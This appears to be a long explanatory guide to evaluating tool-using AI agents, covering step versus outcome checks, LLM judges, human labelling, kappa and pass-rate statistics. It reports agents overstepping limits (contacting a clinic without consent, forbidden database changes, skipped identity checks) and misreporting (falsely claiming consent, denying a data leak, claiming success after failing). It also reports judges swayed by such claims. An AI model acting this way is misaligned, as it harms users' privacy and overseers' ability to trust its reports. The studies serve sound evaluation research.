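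A language model can write an overly narrow list as easily as a person can. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool in which language models extract rules from an agent's instructions, predict a plan for the task, and check the transcript against both. In one airline trial, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Among other things, it flagged the agent for not reloading the reservations to confirm the cancellations, as the predicted plan required, and for remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. Reloading would have been prudent, but few airlines would consider this conversation a failure.

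A step list can also be too lenient. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that such checks cover which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments, but not whether it passed on the right information. An agent could make every expected call and then tell the customer the wrong price.

The τ²-bench booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" is a well-known example of a test that was too narrow. The customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids, so the expected result was a refusal. The model noticed that the policy allowed a cabin upgrade, and that the customer could change the flights after upgrading. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". As Sharma and colleagues explain,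 τ²-bench grades the final database and what the agent tells the customer. The example isn't really an argument against checking steps, because the model failed for reaching an unexpected result, and a grader that ignored its steps would have failed it too.

The airline also may not have wanted this result, since the rule was presumably meant to stop such changes. When the developers changed the policy to explicitly rule out every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole. The pair needed either that clearer policy or a second acceptable final state.

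### Why the steps can still matter

Some steps matter even when the result is right. Sharma and colleagues found seven cases where an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini made account changes without first verifying the customer's identity, although its instructions required it to. If the customer is genuine, the database still ends up in the correct state.

In one case in Vasudevan and colleagues' benchmark, a patient wants a mobility scooter and lets the agent contact a primary care office. In one trial, the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, then also booked an appointment with a wheelchair clinic. It gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and claimed the patient had consented to this. The agent achieved every required outcome, but the patient had never authorised it to contact the clinic.

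In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, covers 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, scheduling a meeting and handling a refund. Each institute designed six of the tasks, then ran all 12 on software it had built itself. Both used the same three language models and ran each model ten times per task.

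The files and databases in these tasks contained information that the agents should not pass on, including passwords, supplier prices and a note about suing a business partner. A fourth model, the LLM judge, read each transcript, including the tool calls, and applied 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria written for the task. Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the meeting was at the right time, and others covered safety, such as whether emails to the partner left out the note about suing.

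Of the 387 trials across both institutes that met every correctness criterion, 198 (51%) failed at least one safety criterion. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's details and prices. In Singapore's trials of this task, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but failed at least one safety criterion each time. The third model met every safety criterion each time.

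In a refund task, the agent found that the customer's profile had an internal risk flag, so a supervisor had to review the case. The agent reminded itself not to mention the flag, but then sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds. It later reported that it had revealed none of this. A check for an unauthorised refund would not have caught the leak.

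The institutes deliberately put sensitive records where the agents would encounter them and counted a trial as unsafe if the agent missed even one criterion, so the 51% figure doesn't estimate how often a company's agent will leak data. For every model and set of tasks, the agents met at least 80% of the applicable safety criteria. The judge's verdicts seem fairly sound. When people reviewed a 10% sample, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's trials and 95.6% in Korea's.

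Many of these leaks would also appear in the final state if it included the emails and posts the agent sent. But unnecessary reading usually shows up only in the transcript or an access log.

### How often a success breaks a rule

Several studies from 2026, including the three already mentioned, count trials that reached the right result but broke a rule on the way. Another is *PolicyGuide* (2026), which tested a system that steers agents through a company's procedures. Two of its authors used the company's policy and technical manual to write the rules and specify the order in which events had to happen. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program to check agents' actions against written rules.

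| Study | Tasks | Successes that broke a rule | What counted as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | τ²-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 of 58 (83%) | Any departure from the extracted rules or predicted plan |
| Cao and colleagues | τ-bench, three models | 27–78%, depending on the model | Disallowed actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions |
| *PolicyGuide* | Telecom support | 52 of 142 (37%) | Broken procedural rules or a wrong order of events |
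| Vasudevan and colleagues | Patient advocacy, 14 models | 254 of 921 (28%) | Missing permission, missing evidence or a prohibited action |
| Yu | τ²-bench airline, two sets of trials | 1 of 152 (1%) and 10 of 189 (5%) | Changes to the database that the rules forbid |

The rates vary so much largely because the studies count different things. Sharma and colleagues found 723 breaches across all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts, and 449 of them consisted of writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. The instructions forbade this, but it rarely hurts anyone. Cao and colleagues counted more serious faults, such as invented prices and policies. On the airline tasks, disallowed actions made up only 24% to 35% of each model's breaches. An LLM judge identified the breaches. The researchers then reviewed all 131 affected airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of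 them for each model.

Yu's figures are low because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the state comparison has already failed the trial. This suggests that comparing final states is good at catching forbidden changes but bad at catching false statements and missing consent. Missing consent was the most common fault in Vasudevan and colleagues' study, affecting 164 of the 254 trials. Breaches also became more common as the cases got harder, rising from 11% of successes on the easiest to 45% on the hardest.

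Counting these breaches can change which model looks best. On the τ-bench retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, at 68% against 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without a breach, the rate was 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

### Requiring only what the policy requires

A reasonable compromise is to check the result, require only the steps that the policy requires, and forbid specific side effects. The benchmark ToolSandbox has a similar design. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it checks for intermediate and final milestones and for forbidden events.

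Vasudevan and colleagues tried a fuller version. To pass, an agent must achieve every required outcome, some of which have several acceptable forms. It must also have permission for each protected operation at the time it acts, use only facts it has confirmed with a source, and avoid the actions the case prohibits. Otherwise it can choose its own steps.

Rules like these could make a case impossible, so a program first has to find a safe route to every outcome and follow it using only what an agent would have. When the researchers gave two models such a route, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%, which shows that agents can satisfy these demanding rules.

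Suppose the shop starts taking refund requests by phone, where callers are not signed in, and adds a rule that the agent must verify the caller's identity before it opens an order. The expectation for the kettle could then be:

- The database shows one refund of $60 on order 1041 and no other change.
- The reply confirms the refund.
- The agent verifies the caller's identity before it opens the order.
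- The agent opens no other customer's records.

If the agents in the earlier kettle trials also verify the caller first, the careful agent that looks up the order twice now passes, as it should, and the hasty agent still passes, because the policy doesn't require the lookup to come before the refund. The shop can add that rule or rely on order 1043 to catch the mistake. An agent that skips the identity check or browses through other customers' orders fails. Even with this compromise, Opus 4.5 would have failed the booking problem unless the author had listed the upgrade as an acceptable result.

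The author should also write the required steps as conditions on actions, such as "the agent has consent before it shares the records". This is better than requiring that "the agent opens the guide to consent", because reading a policy doesn't ensure compliance. In Vasudevan and colleagues' trials, agents could open a guide that explained when they needed consent. Within each model, an average of 29% of the trials in which the agent read the guide still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of those in which it didn't.

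*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of whether workplace agents act only when authorised, treats a lookup as evidence that the agent had access to a fact, not that it understood the fact. It accepts different valid ways of finding the evidence and lets an agent stop early after finding a fact that clearly prohibits the action.

Some rules are hard to check this way. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of their grading because a program could not check them without judging the transcript. Cao and colleagues add that experts follow norms that no policy states, and a grader that works from the policy will miss violations of those norms.

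An agent can also satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing. In one of the Singapore and Korea trials, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The LLM judge rated this safe. The human reviewer said the criterion didn't apply, because the agent had never handled the secrets. Baek and colleagues therefore report both the safety scores and how often a safety criterion did not apply.

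It helps to report results and rule-breaking separately. In the patient-advocacy trials, Claude Opus 5 achieved all the required outcomes 81.6% of the time, but broke a rule in 36% of those successes. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved them 53.9% of the time and broke a rule in 14% of its successes. Which agent is preferable depends on whether an unfinished case does more harm than one finished by breaking a rule.

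## How does a grader compare a free-form result with the expectation?

A program can compare two databases field by field, but it can't check a free-form answer this way because an agent can express the same answer in many different sentences. Suppose a customer asks the shop's refund agent, "Roughly how much would I get back for the rug?" The exact answer is $46.38. Because the customer wants only a rough figure, the test's author accepts any amount within 50 cents of that, as long as the agent gives only one.

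The table shows how four graders treat six replies. Exact matching accepts only the reply "$46.38", while substring matching accepts any reply that contains "$46.38". The numeric grader takes the first number written in digits and accepts it if it is within 50 cents of the expected answer. The LLM judge is a language model given the expected answer and the author's rule about rounding. Its column shows what a capable model should decide, though an actual model may decide differently.

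| Reply | Right verdict | Exact | Substring | Numeric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$46.38" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "You'd get $46.38 back." | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Forty-six dollars and thirty-eight cents." | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| "Not $46.38, I'm afraid. You'd get $41.38." | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
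| "$46.38, $51.38 or $56.38, depending on the fee." | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| "About $46." | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass, if it has the rounding rule |

Exact matching passes no bad replies here, but it fails three good ones. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from WebArena, the web-browsing benchmark. A user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and the agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park. The grader accepts only the park's name, so the agent fails. Test authors often normalise both texts before comparing them, for example by removing capitals, punctuation and the commas inside numbers. "1,200" then matches "1200", but a full sentence still doesn't match a name.

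Exact matching is fair when the task states the format. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count a reply that ignores a stated format as a genuine failure. This rule suits an agent whose output goes into another program better than one that talks to customers.

Substring matching accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts the denial and the list of possible amounts. Zhu and colleagues include both problems in their checklist for benchmark designers, along with answers that are easy to guess. Short answers can also match by accident, because a search for "5" will find it in "$15". In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the expected answer was text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

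Numeric matching handles rounding if the author chooses a tolerance that suits the task. Anthropic describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". But the program still has to pick the right number out of the reply. Taking the last number instead of the first would catch the denial in the table, but would wrongly fail "You'd get $46.38 back within 5 days".

Because of these problems, some researchers have moved from string matching to language models. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that follows WebArena's grading, uses exact and substring matching for some answers and has a model decide whether others mean the same as the expected answer. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 WebArena tasks for a smaller version, WebArena-Lite, corrected 39 of them and loosened the exact matches. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent, replaced WebArena's string matching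 with a majority vote of five LLM judges. The change was meant to stop wrong answers from passing the 176 tasks that used substring matching, and trivial differences from failing answers in the 45 that used exact matching.

### Building an LLM judge

The simplest LLM judge is a model with a prompt that describes the task, shows the agent's work and asks for a verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) includes such a prompt for SWE-bench, the benchmark of bugs in Python projects. The judge reads the bug report and the agent's code changes, and decides whether the changes fix the problem as the maintainers would expect and leave existing features working. It then writes two to five sentences of reasoning, a verdict, and a probability that the fix works.

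That prompt leaves the judge to work out what a correct fix looks like. A judge has an easier job when the test's author supplies the answer. Consider the refund agent's refusal case, in which a customer asks for a refund on order 1043 one day after the deadline. A program can check that the database hasn't changed. The judge only needs to assess the reply, and its prompt could contain:

- the customer's message and the agent's reply;
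- a reference answer: "The shop refuses the refund because the customer asked more than 30 days after delivery";
- one question: "Does the reply give the 30-day limit as the reason for the refusal?";
- the permitted verdicts, "yes", "no" and "unknown", with a sentence of explanation.

A judge that has a reference answer can compare two texts and doesn't have to solve the task itself. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory, a judge with reference answers gave the same verdict as people on 92.67% of 300 answers. But if the reference contains a mistake, the judge will repeat it.

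Longer tasks need several criteria, and models often write them badly. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate websites. The team's early criteria included requirements that the user had never stated. Some criteria also overlapped, so the agent lost points several times for a single mistake. When one model call both wrote the criteria and applied them, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. The team therefore had the model write criteria that didn't overlap, using only the task, before it saw the transcript. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries but will accept ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge first has to find out what was in stock. The team informally estimates that better criteria produced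 about half of the judge's improvement.

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge, with its own clear criteria, for each dimension of the work. A judge that assesses only accuracy should be less affected by a warm tone. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, because it may otherwise make up a basis for its verdict.

The grader in *VeriCUA* (2026) investigates the application after the agent has finished, and it can abstain from giving a verdict. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. A plain judge that had to decide every case was right 78.4% of the time. The comparison favors VeriCUA, because the cases it skipped were probably harder and it gathered more evidence than the plain judge did. Abstaining is still useful, because a team can send the remaining 18% of cases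 to a person, whereas it can't tell which of the plain judge's verdicts are wrong.

### Validating the judge against human labels

An LLM judge can make mistakes that a person would not. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". To find such mistakes, the evaluator has people label a sample of trials and compares their verdicts with the judge's.

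People who label transcripts to check a judge should not see its verdicts. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts each labelled the same 100 transcripts, 20 from each of five agents. They had the same information as the judge, including its instructions and the changes to the database. This makes the comparison fair to the judge, but the comparison can't show whether the experts and the judge all lacked some vital evidence. How researchers count doubtful cases also matters. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), people could mark a result as ambiguous, and the researchers counted this as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the reported figure.

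The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of trials on which the judge and human labelers give the same verdict. Suppose people label 100 trials of the refund agent, with the following results.

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the people on 88 + 2 = 90 trials, or 90%. Yet it passed eight of the ten trials that the agent had failed. The two error rates show this:

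- The false-pass rate is the share of real failures that the judge passes, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-failure rate is the share of real successes that the judge fails, here 2 of 90, or about 2%.

Raw agreement is high because most trials are successes and the judge passes nearly everything. A judge that passed every trial without reading it would also score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, if the judge and the people kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently:

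κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here the judge passes 96% of trials and the people pass 90%, so *p*ₑ = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. If half of the trials had been failures and the judge had kept the same error rates, raw agreement would have been 59%.

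Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when most verdicts are failures. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a rule-based check of whether agents' answers were supported by their tool results. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 transcripts, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge marked 6.4% of the answers as supported and the rule marked 20.9%, so most of the agreement was on answers that both marked as unsupported.

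Kappa also depends on how common passes are, so a low value alone does not prove that a judge is poor. The two error rates are easier to act on. Measuring the false-pass rate requires many real failures, and a random sample from a good agent contains few. The ten failures in this example give only a rough estimate.

### How accurate are judges of agents?

Grading with a language model became popular through work on chatbots. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two replies, and its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time. Deciding whether an agent has finished a job is different because the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps or missing from the transcript.

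Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 web-agent transcripts labelled by six experts. They mainly measured precision, the share of a judge's passes that are real successes. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the trials each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the real successes.

Later judges do better, at least on some tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combined six judging methods with five models and tested them on 931 transcripts of phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The most accurate combination was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt containing the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods were often less accurate. For comparison, pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the transcripts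 before discussing their differences.

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones. They developed the Universal Verifier on 140 transcripts, so the fairer test is a second set of 106, which outside annotators labelled.

| Judge | Model | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
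| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Newer models made the older judges stricter, which reduced false passes but increased false failures. The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failure, but it rejects almost a third of successes. A team can often choose which of these errors to reduce. When Wang and colleagues combined six judges and required three votes for a pass, precision was 90.0% and the judges recognised 93.3% of successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered the share of successes recognised to 67.4%.

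The worst results come from customer service, where success depends on a database and a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench and gave the transcripts, without the expected results, to a GPT-4.1 mini judge. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grading on only 56.2% of conversations. Labels from two people on a sample of 120, weighted to represent the whole set, imply that about 43% of the conversations were failures and that the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those.

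In 11 of the 120, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it. In one, it cancelled a flight reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11, even when Im added the airline's or shop's policy to its prompt. The strongest model Im tried passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A rule that only compared whether the database had changed with whether it should have changed caught all 11 without using a model. Someone has to specify in advance whether a change is due, but the author of a test pair has already done that.

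Judges with specific criteria often agree with people much more closely. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria (κ = 0.89) and 97.0% of whole tasks (κ = 0.94) across 100 transcripts. In *iOSWorld* (2026), agreement on whether the agent succeeded was 89% (κ = 0.77) across 128 transcripts. Both papers tested their own judges, though. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for tool-using agents because they report a single figure from a small sample, with no breakdown by difficulty. A team can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own agent.

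### What sways a judge

The best-documented weakness in judges of agents is that they accept the agent's own account of what it did. In one example from Lù and colleagues, an agent tries several times to apply a search filter, fails, and then writes that it succeeded. The judge repeats the claim and passes the trial.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether five judge models could distinguish real successes on τ²-bench from failures in which the agent claimed success. A judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false claim of success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt contained the full task specification. The models were also much more inclined to judge a task complete if the agent confidently said so than if it admitted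 failure. Model judges handle rewording better than string matching does, but in a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the same task. It was trained on labelled examples, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was transferred between the airline and retail tasks, so it is not a general replacement for a judge. But its success shows that the transcripts contained useful signals that the judges missed.

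Removing the agent's closing message helped the best judge only a little. Rosset and colleagues instead tell their judge to trust screenshots over anything the agent claims. Anthropic recommends grading with programs wherever possible and with models where necessary.

Research on chatbots also found that judges prefer longer answers and answers from their own model. There is less evidence about agents, but Advani saw something like a preference for length on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate personal apps through code. Judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

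Wang and colleagues tested whether judges favour agents from their own model family and found no systematic leniency. Their Qwen judge was harsher on failed trials by a Qwen agent, passing them 8.8 percentage points less often than the comparison predicted, while GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. In *iOSWorld*, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more than a judge from the agent's own family did, but on only 32 transcripts. Choosing a judge from another family is a simple precaution, but judge models also differ in the kinds of errors they make. When Wang and colleagues examined the cases that nearly every judging method got wrong, GPT-5-mini had mostly rejected successes (30 of 48), while Qwen had mostly accepted failures (71 of 78). The Qwen judges often missed a condition in the request, such as that the car park had to be the nearest one.

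### When people should grade

People are too slow and expensive to grade every trial, so they should focus on cases where a program or model is least reliable. They have to label the sample used to validate a judge, and should do so again when the judge's model or prompt changes. Anthropic also recommends structured human grading for subjective work, and notes that fields such as law, finance and healthcare need experts.

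A judge may be good enough for some criteria but not others. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), where agents analyse changing data, a judge and human annotators agreed 98.4% of the time on whether claims were faithful to the evidence and 94.5% on whether the answer covered the key points. They agreed only 76.0% of the time on the quality of the analysis. A team with similar results could leave the first two criteria to the judge and have people review the third.

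People are also useful for checking rejected trials. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failures of agents running on GPT-5.5 and found 47 successes that the original graders had missed. The reviewers accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text and a different order where the order didn't matter. They looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots and the results of actions, and treated the agent's own notes as the weakest evidence. One agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, so the reviewers still counted the trial as a failure. They read only the failures, so they could not find false passes.

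Human labels contain mistakes too. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators who saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success. Nearly all of these changes were from pass to fail, because the judge's reasoning included something the annotators had missed. This is a good reason to have people recheck trials where their verdict differs from a judge's, as long as they first recorded an independent verdict.

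Other disagreements remain after everyone has seen the same evidence. The annotators in that study agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57. Some requests leave room for disagreement about what counts as success, as when a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent uses another. Rosset and colleagues also applied their own guidelines to 30 trials that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled as successes, and counted eight as failures.

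Im's two annotators had the most trouble with policy compliance, at first agreeing on 65% of the conversations. They then met and decided to count only compliance at the end of the conversation, so an agent could correct an earlier misstep. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both annotators now passed more conversations and so would have agreed more often by chance.

If people can't agree on how to apply a criterion, a judge's agreement with their labels means little, and a better model won't fix that. The author should rewrite the criterion or remove it. For example, if two people disagree about whether "About $46" is a good answer to the question about the rug, the author can probably settle it by writing down the 50-cent tolerance.

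## How many test pairs and repeated runs does a reliable pass rate need?

Suppose the refund agent passes 45 of 50 test pairs, and the shop wants to know how often it would handle requests like these correctly. The 90% pass rate could be wrong for two reasons. The 50 pairs are a sample of the requests the shop could test, and another 50 might be easier or harder. The agent's results also vary from one trial to the next, so the same 50 pairs might give 43 passes on another run.

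Rerunning the same pairs reduces only the error that comes from variation between trials. If an agent always passes the same 45 pairs and always fails the other five, the shop learns nothing new from a second run. If an agent instead has a 90% chance of passing each pair, it doesn't matter which pairs the shop chose, and a second trial on an old pair is as informative as a trial on a new one. Real agents fall between these two extremes.

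Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. Let *x* be the agent's true chance of passing a pair, so Var(*x*) measures how much that chance differs between pairs. Let σ² be the average variance between trials on the same pair. With *n* independent pairs and *K* trials of each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

(Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*) / *n*

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Adding pairs shrinks both terms, while adding trials shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Tripling the number of tasks, with one trial each, would also cut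 it by two thirds.

### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' pass rates vary between runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team could therefore run an unchanged agent twice and see its pass rate rise by 3 points. If trials vary independently, the pass rate on a suite of 50 tasks would vary about three times as much as on one of 500.

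The runs differed even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model repeat itself. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change the output. In one pair of these runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) about a bug in the Django web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in one file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

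A low temperature can also change what the team is measuring. With the same harness, one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, and this seems right. The shop should test the agent at the temperature its customers will get.

Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

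### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarize results over several trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several fixes and keep one that works. pass^k is the probability that all *k* trials succeed. It matters more for the refund agent, because every customer with a valid request should get a refund.

If the agent's true chance of passing a pair were *p*, and the trials were independent, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k would be *p*^*k*. Since nobody knows *p*, evaluators run *n* trials, count the successes *c*, and estimate:

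pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Yao and colleagues introduced the second with τ-bench. For a whole suite, the evaluator averages the estimates for each pair.

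Suppose the refund agent passes the boundary-date case in six of eight trials, and the shop wants to know about three trials:

- pass@3 = 1 − C(2, 3)/C(8, 3) = 1 − 0/56 = 1.00
- pass^3 = C(6, 3)/C(8, 3) = 20/56 = 0.36

The pass@3 estimate is 1.00 because only two of the eight trials failed, so any three trials must include a success. The agent could still fail three times in a row in new trials.

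Cubing an estimated pass rate gives too high an estimate of pass^3 on average. Anthropic's guide uses this calculation, which is correct when the agent's true success rate is known. Here the 75% is only an estimate from eight trials, and cubing it gives 0.75³ = 0.42. The bias is easier to see with an agent whose true success rate is 50%, which has a 12.5% chance of passing three trials in a row. If many testers each ran three trials and cubed the rate they saw, their answers would average 25%, because the lucky testers would overshoot by more than the unlucky ones would undershoot. The estimator above avoids this bias by choosing three different trials from the eight, which gives 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.36. For pass@k, the shortcut gives too low an estimate on average.

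Both estimators need independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who count *n* as the number of tests run on a single piece of generated code. Running twenty tests on one piece of code still counts as one attempt. The paper adds that *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*.

### How consistent are agents?

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Later agents still fail to repeat many of their successes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as insurance claims and hotel bookings. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives figures for a smaller model trained on generated tasks. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every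 task.

| Benchmark and model | One trial | All *k* trials | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | under 25% (*k* = 8) | 2% |
| τ²-bench retail, LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% (*k* = 4) | 44% |
| 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (*k* = 20) | under 0.1% |
| 507 business tasks, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (*k* = 20) | under 0.1% |
| 507 business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (*k* = 20) | under 0.1% |

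The agents score much higher than the figures in the last column because their failures are concentrated on certain tasks, so a team shouldn't calculate pass^k from the suite's overall pass rate. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the business tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of them at least once but only 11% every time.

The rows cover different tasks and values of *k*, so they don't show a trend. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring one in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of trials that passed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent passes four of the five trials. Consistency was low for all the models, and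 the researchers' broader measure of reliability improved only slightly over the period. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. High consistency doesn't always mean good performance, since an agent that fails every trial also scores 1.

Agents may be less reliable with difficult customers. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), where the simulated users express emotions, the strongest agents solved only about a third of the tasks in all three trials.

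### A confidence interval for a small suite

A confidence interval is a range around the measured pass rate. Evaluators usually choose a 95% interval, meaning the method gives a range that contains the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the refund agent passes 40 of 50 independent pairs with one trial each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points, and the interval is 69% to 91%.

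This version works well for thousands of questions but badly for small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller suites. If an agent passes every question, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the observed results, was also unreliable.

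Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. For a pass rate *p̂* from *n* pairs, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 40 passes in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is roughly 67% to 89%, so the shop can't tell whether the agent fails one request in three or one in nine.

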